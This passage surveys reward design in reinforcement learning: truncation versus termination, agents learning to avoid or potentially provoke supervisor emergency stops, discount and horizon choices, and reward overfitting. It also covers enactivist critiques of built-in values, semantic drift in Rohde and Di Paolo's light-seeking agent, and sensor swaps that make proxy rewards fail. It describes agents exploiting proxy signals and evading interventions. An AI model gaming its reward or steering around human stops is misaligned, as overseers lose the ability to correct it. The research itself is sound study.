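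Pardo and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. They trained it in episodes of only 200 steps, and with truncation it learned to hop for at least a million steps. When they made the time limit part of the task and let the robot see how much time was left, it threw itself forward at the end and fell, because a fall after the limit did not reduce its reward. This works well if the task ends at the limit, but not if the robot has to keep walking.

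### When a supervisor stops the agent

The distinction matters most when a person can stop a robot. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies robots whose supervisor has an emergency stop. The method starts with a partly skilled policy, usually trained by imitating an expert. It gives a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise, and discourages the robot from departing far from the original policy.

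One experiment on a simulated lunar lander set the reward for interventions to zero, giving the agent no explicit reason to change its behaviour, but recorded each emergency stop as a termination. The agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. Each stop removed all the reward the agent could still have earned by following its original policy, and this loss dominated what it learned. By the logic of EarlyTerm, if the agent had expected a net loss of reward from continuing, it would have learned to provoke stops instead.

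Pronovost and colleagues solved the problem by treating an intervention as a truncation. This changes the target at an intervention from $-e$ to $-e + \gamma V(s')$, where $e$ is 1 when the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise. The agent then receives a penalty of 1 for an intervention, as the designers intended, but no longer loses the value of the rest of the flight. In one set of lunar-lander tests with this rule, the agent landed successfully 99 per cent of the time. The supervisor in all these experiments was a program, so they do not show how well the method works with inconsistent human supervisors.

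Another option is to make the penalty for an intervention explicit and limit it. *Res-HIL* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, penalises the few steps before a human takes over, the last most heavily. Only the first few takeovers in an episode count, and the designers set the penalty so that it does not outweigh the task reward.

Some designers deliberately use termination to discourage unwanted behavior. In *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, a robot that breaks a constraint loses all future reward with probability $\delta$, although it keeps moving in the simulation. This multiplies its expected future reward by $1-\delta$, which is a punishment only if that reward is positive. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same method for robots that climb and jump, therefore adds a bonus of 0.5 at every step and raises any negative total to zero. Without these adjustments,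 a robot whose expected future reward was negative could gain by breaking a constraint.

A stop can also reveal what the person wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models a passenger in a self-driving car whose discomfort builds up with each bad manoeuvre until they end the ride. The agent does not see the discomfort, but it estimates how much each manoeuvre adds by tracking when the passenger ends the ride and when they don't.

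### Discounts, horizons and thresholds

If the chance of stopping is the same at every step, termination has the same effect as a discount factor. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ acts as though each step had a 1 per cent chance of being its last. The designer may have picked 0.99 only because learning was stable at that value, but the choice can still change which outcome the agent prefers. Suppose a robot vacuum can reach one crumb in 2 steps or a pile worth three crumbs in 20. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the crumb is worth 0.98 and the pile 2.45. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the crumb is worth 0.81 and the pile only 0.36. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list discounting among the sources of misalignment, alongside shaping and trial-and-error design.

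The time horizon can have a similar effect. Pardo and colleagues placed an agent on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner, where each move carried a penalty of 1. With three steps available, the best policy was to go to the nearest goal if there was time and otherwise to stay put, whereas with no limit it was to go to the goal worth 50.

Designers can check such choices by comparing whole outcomes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) does this with a simple driving task. A safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it scores higher than staying parked, even though most people would not want that driver on the road. If a crash returned −100, the policy would average −1 and staying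 parked would score higher.

People also have to decide what counts as success when they evaluate the trained agent. Pronovost and colleagues follow the simulator's documentation and count a lunar landing as successful if the total reward is at least 200. A flight that earns 199 then counts as a failure, just as a crash does, and any mistake in the reward also affects the measure of success.

The choice of metric can matter even more. In another of their experiments, the simulated supervisor intervened only when the lander descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground, whereas one that also used the original policy learned to land. Both avoided interventions, so someone who judged them by their intervention rates would not have seen that only one could land.

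### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Designers usually adjust a reward until the trained agent scores well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A reward designed this way risks becoming tailored to the algorithm and settings used in the trials.

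Booth and colleagues tested this on a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty animal, whose score is again the number of steps without hunger. Here each episode lasts 200 steps, and the score adds up over all of training. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents ten times on each of 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by score.

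Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking of reward functions almost unrelated to the old one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. One reward function gave 0.1 when the animal was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs with this function, the average score was between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but between about 5,000 and 20,000 with 0.99. A comparison of four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions found correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

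Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had discarded scored at least 20,000 points more than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, a participant's final reward scored 1,031, while a reward they had rejected scored 138,092. Participants could easily be counted as overfitting, since one such gap under any of the three algorithms was enough.

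Of the 30 participants, 16 submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but fewer than half worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand by the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step. The participant had ranked the four conditions by how good they seemed, without working out how much reward the agent would accumulate by staying in each. 83 per cent of participants reasoned this way at some point, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate.

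The study covers one small task with a known correct score, and real projects often lack such a score. The study's score also rewards fast learning, because it counts steps throughout training. A designer who cared only about the finished policy might rank the same reward functions differently.

Muslimani and colleagues later proposed a way to check a reward and discount factor without training an agent. A person ranks some possible courses of behaviour, and the check measures how well this ranking agrees with the one implied by the reward and discount factor together. Eleven practitioners tried it on the hungry and thirsty task, and it raised by 41 per cent their success rate at choosing rewards that trained good policies. The check covers only the behaviour the person has ranked, so it can miss a loophole nobody thought to include.

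Automating the design does not necessarily remove the problem. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a language-model system produces both candidate rewards and the metrics for choosing among them. Some results suggest its rewards may overfit the random seed used during the search.

### Endings and success tests depend on sensors too

Outside a simulator, termination conditions and success tests must rely on measurements, just as rewards do. A vacuum cleaner's run might end when its battery voltage falls below a limit or when its camera recognises the dock, and the manufacturer might count the run as a success if the last picture shows a clean floor. A new camera or an ageing voltage meter changes the results of these tests, even though the rules stay the same. Tests that use a learned representation can also change when engineers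 retrain the network, and a learned success test can stop an episode on the wrong object.

A false ending can teach the robot either to avoid or to seek out the place where it occurs, depending on the reward. Suppose a dusty lens causes the robot's software to mistake a white radiator for the dock and end the run there. If the robot earns reward for collecting dirt, it loses the reward for all the dirt it could still have collected. With further training it will learn to avoid the radiator, and the floor around it will stay dirty. If the robot instead loses a point for every second it runs, it will learn to drive straight to the radiator.

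A faulty success test changes what the robot learns only if someone trains on the result, but it misleads the people who decide whether to keep using the robot. An emergency stop can avoid the problem if the person holding it watches the flat directly, but a remote operator who sees only the robot's camera feed has the same dusty view as the robot.

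## Why do critics say that built-in values fail when perception changes?

The objection began as a criticism of a theory of the brain. From the late 1970s, the biologist Gerald Edelman argued that brains learn by a process like natural selection, and that a few values supplied by evolution steer this process in useful directions. Roboticists borrowed the idea in the 1990s. Some colleagues, who agreed that intelligence depends on having a body, objected that a value fixed before birth cannot keep its meaning while the body and behaviour change. A built-in value does much the same job as a reward function, so the objection is also relevant to reinforcement learning.

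### Edelman's value systems

Edelman (1993) observes in *Neural Darwinism* that no two brains have the same fine wiring, and that a newborn animal meets a world that is not already sorted into objects and events. A program written in advance would struggle with both. In Edelman's theory, the developing brain instead produces a large variety of circuits, and experience strengthens those whose activity happens to lead to useful behaviour.

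In Edelman's theory, value systems determine which behaviour is useful. These are specialised networks that respond to the results of an animal's actions and need no experience to do so. His group tested the idea on Darwin III, a simulated creature with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm. One of its values, "seeing is better than not seeing", is implemented as a rule that whenever the centre of the eye receives strong stimulation, the connections that were active just before become stronger. An eye movement that happens to bring an object into the centre of view therefore becomes more likely, and with enough experience the eye follows any moving object. Another value, which favours having the hand near an object, turns the arm's random flailing into reaching. Without the value networks, the creature's movements never settled into a pattern.

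The group also built a metre-high wheeled robot with a camera and a magnetic snout. It learned to sort blocks by how much light they reflected, using value signals that arrived through the snout when it touched a block. When the researchers cut the value circuits, the robot did not sort the blocks.

In reinforcement learning terms, the value signal is a reward computed from the creature's own observations. Friston (2012), in *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain*, recalls telling a meeting at Edelman's institute about the formal links between value learning and dynamic programming, which reinforcement learning also draws on. Edelman, who called this kind of mathematical treatment "mathematosis", sent Friston to the library for six months to read the great biologists. Later researchers openly combined value systems with reinforcement learning. Merrick (2010), for example, in *A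 Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, proposed a neural network that connects various value systems to reinforcement learning in robots.

Built-in values have an advantage over built-in movements. A fixed motor program for reaching will miss if the arm is longer than the one it was designed for. A built-in value that rewards having the hand near the object works with a long or short arm, because the agent learns the movements. Even critics such as Rohde and Di Paolo (2006), in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, grant that this makes behaviour more flexible.

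The roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued in their textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999) that any autonomous robot needs a value system to judge what is good for it, but they conceded that such systems face a trade-off between being specific and being general. A robot vacuum with a built-in value for touching the skirting board with its brush would learn to clean along walls and little else. If its only value were to still be running the next day, nearly any behaviour would satisfy it, including never leaving the dock.

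Edelman's own group soon relaxed the assumption that the value system is wholly fixed. In *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994) let experience change the connections leading into the value system but kept the innate values fixed. Previously neutral cues then acquired value for the simulated creature, and the value system's responses could transfer from one sense to another. This design resembles a reinforcement-learning agent with a fixed reward and a learned value function, which can also learn that a new signal predicts reward.

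### Rutkowska's objection

The developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska asked in *Computation, Dynamics and Sensory-Motor Development* (1996) whether such value schemes were a "vestigial 'ghost in the machine'", meaning a reduced version of the inner controller that this style of robotics had hoped to do without. She repeated the question in *What's value worth?* (1997), the paper that later critics cite.

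She objects that the designers of Darwin III built their own description of the task into it. An observer who watches the arm after training would say that it reaches for objects. The value scheme already treats "hand near object" as good, so it includes from the start the outcome that a theory of development should explain. Crediting the scheme to evolution doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then explain how the scheme evolved.

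She also doubts that Darwin III acquires a skill, rather than tuning one it largely has already. She compares it to newly hatched chicks, whose pecks scatter widely at first and close in on the grain over a couple of weeks. In an experiment from the 1950s, chicks wore prisms that shifted their view sideways. Their pecks also drew closer together with practice, but stayed centered on a point to one side of the grain.

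The chicks are a rare case in this debate of an animal whose perception changed. They show that a built-in arrangement can fail when the senses shift, as the critics say, and that a living animal does not necessarily recover, at least for chicks of that age.

Rutkowska's last complaint is that a value scheme can be too narrow. Scheier and Pfeifer had built a robot that learned which objects it could grasp or push, with a separate value scheme for each action. The robot might slap or shake an object by chance, but no scheme would reinforce the action, so the robot could never take it up as babies do. Darwin III's scheme for reaching is also narrow, because it specifies the hand. Rutkowska notes elsewhere in the paper that people born with limb differences caused by thalidomide often grasp things with their feet. A scheme that rewards only a hand near an object would not encourage them to do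 this.

Rutkowska's 1997 paper proposes moving toward a "more general purpose style of value", but this is subject to Pfeifer and Scheier's trade-off. In 1993, Edelman and his colleague Olaf Sporns had suggested that several value systems might interact, some more specific than others. Such a hierarchy could ease the trade-off, but all its values would still be built in from the start.

Some of these criticisms don't matter to an engineer who builds a robot vacuum cleaner, wants to decide in advance what it should achieve, and doesn't mind if the design doesn't explain infant development. But the narrowness of built-in values is a practical problem, because a reward defined in terms of a particular hand or camera may stop making sense when that part is replaced.

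### The enactive argument

Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, develop these doubts into a general argument about living things. For them, what is good for an organism is what helps it to keep itself going. In outline, the argument runs:

1. A built-in value is a mechanism, fixed before the organism acts, that marks certain signals or situations as good or bad.
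2. Its verdicts are reliable only while those signals keep the relation to the organism's survival that they had when evolution selected the mechanism.
3. Illness, injury and new ways of perceiving can change that relation within a lifetime.
4. After such a change, what is good for the organism depends on the kind of system it has become, whatever the mechanism signals.
5. So no built-in mechanism determines what is good for an organism. Value arises from the whole organism in its dealings with its environment.

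Di Paolo and his co-authors accept that water and food are good for nearly every animal, but they deny that a component inside the animal makes them good. They support this with a thought experiment in which a mutation changes the built-in value "food is good" to "poison is good". If the mechanism determined what was good, poison would now be good for the mutant, even as it died. This seems absurd, and it is more sensible to say that the mutant has a faulty mechanism.

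Reinforcement-learning researchers already accept a version of this point when they distinguish a proxy reward from what the designer wants, but they judge failure by a different standard. Poison is bad for the mutant because it kills the mutant. The robot is unaffected whether it removes dirt or covers it with a rug, and covering it is bad because the owner wanted the dirt gone.

In 1969, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita's group relayed camera images to an array of small stimulators that pressed on the skin of blind people, who came to perceive visually with the device. Di Paolo and colleagues ask what built-in mechanism could have assigned the meaning of light patterns to a tickling on the skin. Evolution could not have prepared one, since no ancestor wore such a device. The case supports the step about change within a lifetime, because it shows that the same touch on the skin can come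 to stand for something entirely different.

Sensory substitution is weaker evidence that values change. A blind user who learns that a spreading patch of pressure means an approaching object has learned something about the world, but bumping into things is still bad, as it was before. A reinforcement-learning agent could adapt in a similar way with a fixed reward function. Suppose an owner replaces a robot vacuum's camera with microphones, and its reward comes from a scale in the dust bin. The robot will blunder about at first, but it can learn which echoes lead to dirt. Its policy and value function change completely, while its reward function stays the same. The case is therefore evidence against built-in values that depend on the sense that changed, but not against those that depend on something else.

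The other case is a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug during a long illness. Eventually the patient can survive a dose that would kill most people, but would die without the drug. The same substance has gone from harmful to necessary because the patient's metabolism has reorganised around it, not because the signal has acquired a new meaning. A built-in mechanism that marked the drug as poison would once have been right but would now kill the patient. The case supports both the step about change and the step that makes goodness depend on the state of the whole organism.

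A defender of built-in values can answer that only a specific value, such as "avoid this substance", has failed, and that a general one, such as keeping the body's chemistry within safe limits, would still be correct. But a general value is often harder to learn from, as Singh and colleagues showed with their hungry and thirsty animal. The designer of a fixed specification may therefore have to choose between a signal that an agent can learn from quickly and one that remains correct when circumstances change.

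Di Paolo and colleagues compare placing value in a local mechanism to saying that "the speed of a car is in the gas pedal". The comparison is fair as a point about explanation, but a pedal can still be an excellent place to control speed from, as long as it stays connected to the engine. Similarly, their broader conclusion about where value comes from could be correct even if a built-in signal tracked value well for an entire lifetime. Designers most need to know what breaks the connection between the signal and value, and the critics have an experiment that addresses this.

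### An agent that learned to avoid the light

Rohde and Di Paolo simulated an agent simple enough for them to see exactly what its value signal responds to. It is a disc on two wheels, with one light sensor facing 60 degrees to the left and another 60 degrees to the right. Each sensor covers half the horizon, so both detect a light that is roughly straight ahead and neither detects one directly behind. The sensors are either on or off, so a single reading doesn't show how far away the light is. In each trial the agent meets four to six lights in turn, at random angles and at distances of 10 to 30 times its own width.

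A small neural network connects the agent's sensors to its wheels and to one extra neuron, whose output serves as the value signal. Rohde and Di Paolo set the connections with an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of networks (here 30), keeps the best and varies them to produce the next generation. The score was essentially how much of the distance to each light the agent closed, averaged over the trial, multiplied by how closely the value signal followed the agent's progress. In this first experiment, the signal did not influence the agent's movements.

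They chose one evolved network to analyse in detail because it was simple and used the most common strategy. It has almost no memory and responds to the sensors.

| Sensors that detect the light | Value signal | Movement | Usual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | about 0 | Slowly forward, drifting right | Light not yet found |
| Right only | about 0 | Sharper right turn | Light not yet found |
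| Both | about 0.5 | Almost straight | Approaching the light |
| Left only | about 0.8 | Left turn | Circling the light |

Seeing a light on the left has no value in itself, yet this signal follows the agent's progress remarkably well because of how the agent moves. The agent turns right until its left sensor detects the light, and that sensor then stays on. As the agent approaches, the light repeatedly enters and leaves the right sensor's range, and the periods when both sensors detect it get shorter. At the end, the agent circles anticlockwise with the light always on its left. Averaged over a short period, the signal therefore rises as the distance to the light falls.

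Di Paolo and colleagues describe another experiment in which people used movement in the same way. Blindfolded volunteers wore a light detector on one finger, which produced a single on-off touch signal. With the wrist held still, they could find only the general direction of a lamp. Once they could move the wrist, they also learned to perceive the lamp's distance.

Rohde and Di Paolo then started from the evolved agent and ran evolution again, scoring agents by how high their own value signal was instead of by their distance to the light. Evolution could change only the strengths of the three connections from the sensors to the wheels. The sensors and the connections of the neuron that produced the signal stayed the same. This imitated Edelman's theory, in which a fixed value system selects among circuits that can change.

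The agent's light seeking deteriorated quickly, although its connections had changed only slightly. After 50 generations it drove in a large circle that avoided the light.

Circling widely raised the agent's average signal because a wide circle keeps the light on the left just as well as a tight one, so the agent could skip the approach. As a rough example, suppose the agent has 600 time steps with each light. With its original strategy, it might spend 100 steps searching at a signal of 0, 200 approaching at an average of 0.6, and 300 circling at 0.8, for an average of 0.6. If it instead begins a wide circle as soon as the light is on its left, it still searches for 100 steps but spends the other 500 at 0.8, for an average of 0.67.

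### Semantic drift

Rohde and Di Paolo call this process semantic drift. A high signal initially correlated with being near the light. Selection for a high signal changed the behaviour, which weakened this correlation, and further selection then pushed the behaviour towards something else. The signal responded to the sensors in the same way throughout.

Bayes' rule makes the mechanism explicit. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that an agent with policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $P(o \mid s)$ be the chance that its sensors deliver observation $o$ in that state. When the agent receives $o$, the probability that it is in state $s$ is

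$$P_\pi(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\, d_\pi(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s')\, d_\pi(s')}$$

Suppose the agent at first spends 45 per cent of its time near the light and 5 per cent far from it, with the light on its left in both cases. When only the left sensor is on, the agent is near the light nine times out of ten. If the shares later change to 5 and 75 per cent, the agent is near the light one time in sixteen when it gets the same reading.

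A signal can therefore stop indicating what it used to, either because a new or damaged sensor changes $P(o \mid s)$ or because new behaviour changes $d_\pi(s)$. In this experiment only the behaviour changed.

The formula also implies that behaviour alone cannot cause drift if a reading never occurs in a bad state. $P(o \mid s)$ is then zero for every bad state, so the reading indicates a good state whatever the agent does. A contact switch on the lamp would come close to meeting this condition, as would the snout of Edelman's robot if nothing but a block could trigger it. A sensor fault could still make the reading unreliable by producing it in a bad state.

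Late in one trial of the first experiment, a new light happened to appear on the agent's left. The value signal stayed fairly high although the light was far away, which counted as an error under the researchers' measure. Rohde and Di Paolo defend the high signal because the agent was about to reach the light. Their defense suggests another explanation for the failure, that the signal resembles a value function, which forecasts success for an agent that behaves in a certain way. The forecast is accurate only while the agent behaves that way, and using the signal as a reward removes that condition.

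Rohde and Di Paolo also looked into why the decline was so fast. They took agents that were already good at finding lights and evolved a value signal on top, freezing the light-seeking behaviour in some runs and letting it keep evolving in others. On average, the agents with frozen behaviour did better on both measures, while in the other runs good solutions kept deteriorating. Rohde and Di Paolo had expected the opposite, because agents that were still evolving could adapt their movements to make progress easier to estimate. They infer that the signal is accurate only if the behaviour hardly varies, which makes it poorly suited to guiding changes in behaviour.

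### How far the experiment reaches

The same simulation contains a fixed standard that did not drift. The original agent evolved under a score that the researchers wrote in advance, which the software calculated partly from the true distance to the light. That score produced light seeking, and agents evolved on the light-seeking measure alone were even better at it. The later value signal failed because it was computed from two on-off sensors whose readings indicated progress only for one style of movement. Being fixed cannot explain the failure, since both the signal and the light-seeking measure stayed fixed during selection.

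On this reading, the experiment resembles Osei's cleaning grid and its rugs. Osei's designer wrote the faulty signal, but Rohde and Di Paolo's signal evolved alongside the behaviour it tracked, without being selected for its ability to guide learning. A signal that engineers had designed to guide learning, or that evolution had tested in that role over many generations, might hold up much better.

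Di Paolo and colleagues themselves call the deterioration "hardly surprising", given how the signal works. They use it to show that a value system also needs a guarantee that its signal keeps its meaning while behaviour changes. They accept that designers can provide this guarantee in a robot with a limited range of behaviour, and cite a 1995 robot whose value system worked. Rohde and Di Paolo likewise say that a value system can work if its designers fully separate it from the rest of the agent and specify its meaning in advance.

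Critics doubt that a living body can contain a fixed value system, because living material is constantly changing. The rest of the organism simply follows the value signal, so it could not notice if the signal went wrong. Critics also argue that a rigid system could never produce new values for situations the organism's ancestors did not face. The objection about undetected errors is stronger against a theory of the brain than against a robot, whose designers can bolt a scale to the dust bin and inspect it every year, but it still applies to a robot that nobody inspects.

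Rohde and Di Paolo also draw the broader conclusion that an "embodied value system" is a contradiction in terms, but one deliberately simple agent cannot establish that. It does show that a signal can track success closely and still be useless as a guide, which is a useful warning for neuroscientists who find brain activity that rises with success. In some of Rohde and Di Paolo's other networks, the neuron that seemed to estimate performance also helped to steer by passing on an inverted copy of the right sensor's signal. A value signal that depends on the body but responds only to contact with the lamp would avoid the failure they demonstrated.

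As evidence about changes in perception, the experiment depends on what one counts as perception. By an engineer's definition nothing perceptual changed, because the agent had the same sensors, and its value neuron processed their signals in the same way. An enactivist can reply that perceiving consists partly in moving, as with the volunteers who could judge distance only when they moved their wrists. An agent that moves differently then also perceives differently, and the experiment is a direct test of the objection. Either way, it does not show what a fixed value would do after someone changed the sensors. (Di Paolo had earlier swapped the left and right sensors of a different simulated robot, which regained its light seeking, but that robot had no separate value system.)

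### The criticism applied to reinforcement learning

In May 2026, Rafiee and Sutton restated the criticism for reinforcement learning. This time it came partly from within the field, since Sutton had proposed the reward hypothesis two decades earlier. They ask whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standards it uses come from the agent itself.

Rafiee and Sutton find that a supervised-learning program, which learns from examples people have labelled, neither checks its own performance nor sets its own standards. It learns whether an answer was right only if someone supplies the label. A control system such as a thermostat does better, since it constantly compares the temperature with a target, but someone else chose the target. Reinforcement learning goes further, because the agent judges whole courses of behaviour by what they eventually led to. Rafiee and Sutton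 think this agrees with the enactive view, as does the fact that the agent gathers its own experience by acting, though they call this a structural similarity and not an equivalence. But the agent's standards, like the thermostat's target, still come from someone else.

Rutkowska objects to values that are fixed, whereas Rafiee and Sutton object to rewards that come from outside the agent. Edelman's value systems are part of the animal, but Rutkowska's objection applies to them because they are fixed before the animal has any experience. If a vacuum maker sent out an amended reward function every month, Rafiee and Sutton's objection would still apply, because the revisions would come from outside the robot.

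Rafiee and Sutton mention several attempts to give agents standards that are more their own. In work on intrinsic motivation, for example, an agent is rewarded for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings. They regard this as progress but conclude that no existing method derives an agent's standards from its own organisation, as the enactive view requires. A designer also still writes the formula for such a reward in advance, and the formula stays fixed even though what the agent finds rewarding changes as it learns.

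Their paper contains no experiment, and they say they have not made the enactive concepts measurable. For instance, they leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills in practice. They argue that an agent's body shapes what it can perceive, so altering a robot's form can alter its perceptual abilities, but they do not claim that a reward function imposed from outside fails when this happens. To test that, someone would have to train an agent, change its sensors but not its reward function, and see whether further learning restores the behaviour the designer wanted.

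## Which fixed rewards break when the sensors change, and which do not?

The simplest version of that test uses a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and if it moves into an end wall it stays where it is. Its sensor reports "left end" in cell 1, "middle" in cells 2 and 3, and "right end" in cell 4. The designer wants the agent at the right end and counts one point for every step that finishes there. Starting from cell 2, an agent that always goes right arrives on its second step and scores 9 points in 10 steps, while an agent that always goes left scores 0.

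Suppose a technician refits the sensor with two wires crossed, so that it reports "right end" in cell 1 and "left end" in cell 4. The corridor, the motors and the reward function stay the same.

### A reward from the position and a reward from the sensor

One reward gives the agent 1 for every step on which a pressure plate under cell 4 is down. Another gives 1 whenever the sensor reports "right end". The two rewards always agree before the swap. The table shows what each gives over ten steps from cell 2 after the swap.

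| Behaviour | Designer's score | Plate reward | Sensor reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The plate reward is still correct, although the agent may have to relearn how to earn it. An agent that always goes right has nothing to relearn. An agent that looks one step ahead and relies on its old value function will go left from cell 2, because it has learned to expect a high return wherever the sensor reads "right end". It gets no reward there, and experience gradually corrects its value function.

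With the sensor reward, learning after the swap does harm. An agent that stopped learning before the swap keeps going right, so the designer's score doesn't change, although the agent's measured reward drops from 9 to 0. An agent that is still learning will eventually try the left end, receive 1 on every step, and stay there. Its measured reward then rises to 10 while the designer's score falls to 0. Someone who monitored only the measured reward would repair the first agent and leave the second one running.

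Whether a reward breaks depends on whether the change affects what the reward is computed from, as with the vacuum cleaner rewarded by a scale in its dust bin. A reward model that scores camera images can break in the same way as the sensor reward. The plate is also a sensor, so a technician who moved it to cell 1 would break the plate reward and leave the sensor reward intact. In practice, "computed from the true position" means computed from a measurement that this particular change does not affect.

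### A reward from the agent's model

A third reward gives the agent 1 whenever its model of the world places it in cell 4. If the model takes the agent's location straight from the latest sensor report, this reward is the same as the sensor reward. A better model also tracks the agent's moves.

Suppose the agent knows that it starts in cell 2. It goes right twice and expects the report "right end", but gets "left end". Either the sensor's wires are crossed or the motors are running backwards. Reversed motors would have taken the agent to cell 1 on its first move, so it would have received "left end" one step earlier. The agent can therefore conclude that the sensor is at fault, reinterpret the reports and stay in cell 4, which makes the reward correct again without anyone having changed it.

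If the agent starts in a random cell and doesn't know which, counting moves no longer helps. A crossed sensor and reversed motors then produce identical experiences. In both cases, pressing "right" leads to the report "left end", and pressing "left" leads to the report "right end". But to reach the right end, the agent should press "right" if the sensor is crossed and "left" if the motors are reversed.

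The agent has to fall back on how likely each fault was to begin with. If its model puts the chance of a crossed sensor at one in 1,000 and that of reversed motors at one in 10,000, it will be about 91 per cent confident that the sensor is to blame, and it will go to the correct end. If the designer left sensor faults out of the model, it will blame the motors and settle in cell 1. The reward function is the same in both cases, so its success depends on which faults the designer thought to include. (The agent's four cells at least stay in place here, unlike in a longer corridor devised by Peter de Blanc, where a model with different cells replaces the old one.)

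### When the motors are mirrored too

Now suppose the technician both crosses the sensor's wires and reverses the motors, and the agent starts in a random cell. Pressing "right" moves the agent left, and the sensor reports "right end" when it reaches cell 1. The agent's actions therefore lead to the same pattern of sensor readings as before.

To see that the match is exact, renumber the cells from the other end, so that cell $i$ becomes cell $5-i$. In the new numbering, pressing "right" raises the cell number by one, the sensor reports "right end" in cell 4, and the agent is equally likely to start anywhere. This is the original corridor. For any way of choosing actions, every history $h$ of actions and reports therefore has the same probability as before:

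$$P_{\text{mirrored}}(h) = P_{\text{original}}(h)$$

A standard that the agent computes from its own history must then give the same results as before. This applies to the sensor reward, the model reward, a network that keeps learning from the agent's reports, and a bonus for predicting those reports well. The agent presses "right" and arrives at the wrong end, but it has every internal sign of success.

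Something outside this loop can reveal the error. With the pressure plate still under cell 4, the agent would receive no reward at the end it mistakes for the right one, and could learn to press "left". A person watching the corridor could also reveal the error. A lamp at one end would make the corridor asymmetrical, which would help if the agent could sense the lamp and remembered which end it used to be at. Real flats are rarely symmetrical, and a robot vacuum with a mirrored camera and wheels would find its old map reversed. An exact match like the one in the corridor must therefore be rare, but a robot with few sensors in a plain room could come close.

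Critics of built-in values can cite this example as a case where an agent goes wrong and has no means of noticing. But they can't offer learned or self-generated values as a solution, because those would draw on the same history. Defenders of built-in values can't reply that a good enough world model will always detect a change in the sensors.

An enactivist might answer that nothing has gone wrong for the agent, since it is no worse off in cell 1 than in cell 4. If its charger were in cell 4, the agent would run down its battery in cell 1 and have a different experience than before. But an enactivist who gives this answer also accepts that an agent can meet its own standards perfectly while failing its designer.

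### People who see the world displaced or reversed

Wearing prisms can have an effect similar to crossing a sensor. People learn to point accurately within minutes when prisms shift their view sideways, unlike the chicks in Rutkowska's example, but they need weeks when prisms invert the view, for instance by exchanging left and right. Lillicrap, Moreno-Briseño and colleagues (2013), in *Adapting to inversion of the visual field*, attribute the difference to how each change affects the way people learn from errors.

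When the hand appears too far to the left of a target, a person normally corrects to the right. This assumes that moving the hand to the right also moves it to the right in the visual field. Let $k$ describe how the seen error really responds to a change in the movement, and let $\hat k$ be the person's estimate of it. Lillicrap and colleagues call quantities such as $k$ sensitivity derivatives. If the person corrects a fraction $\eta$ of the error $e$ on each attempt, then in a simple version of the idea the next error is

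$$e' = (1 - \eta\, k\, \hat k)\, e$$

With normal or displaced vision, $k$ and $\hat k$ are both 1. If the person corrects a quarter of the error each time, an error of 20 degrees shrinks to 15 and then to about 11. Reversed vision changes $k$ to −1. If $\hat k$ stays at 1, the same error grows to 25 degrees and then to about 31. The person has to change the learning rule before practice can help.

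When Lillicrap and colleagues tested people with reversed vision, their pointing got worse and then better, but the improvement was uneven, and their performance was still unstable after eight days of continuous reversal. If people could smoothly relearn the sign, they should improve steadily after the initial decline. The researchers suspect an unknown mechanism, perhaps a mixture of conscious strategy and unconscious learning.

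Even a small reversal can be hard to learn. In *Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach* (Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson, 2026), 42 people reached for targets 10 degrees to either side of their midline. They saw a cursor in place of their hand. For 22 of them, the cursor's path was rotated by 20 degrees. For the other 20, it was mirrored across the midline, which also put the cursor 20 degrees off when they reached straight for a target. After 240 reaches, everyone in the rotation group had learned to hit the targets, but only 11 people in the mirror group had.

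The cursor then disappeared, and the researchers asked everyone to ignore what they had learned and aim straight at the target. People from the rotation group still reached off to one side, which suggests that part of their learning was unconscious. Heirani Moghaddam and colleagues found no such aftereffect in the mirror group, even among those who had learned the task. Longer practice doesn't seem to change this. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, 12 people practised with a larger reversal for five days and showed no aftereffects either.

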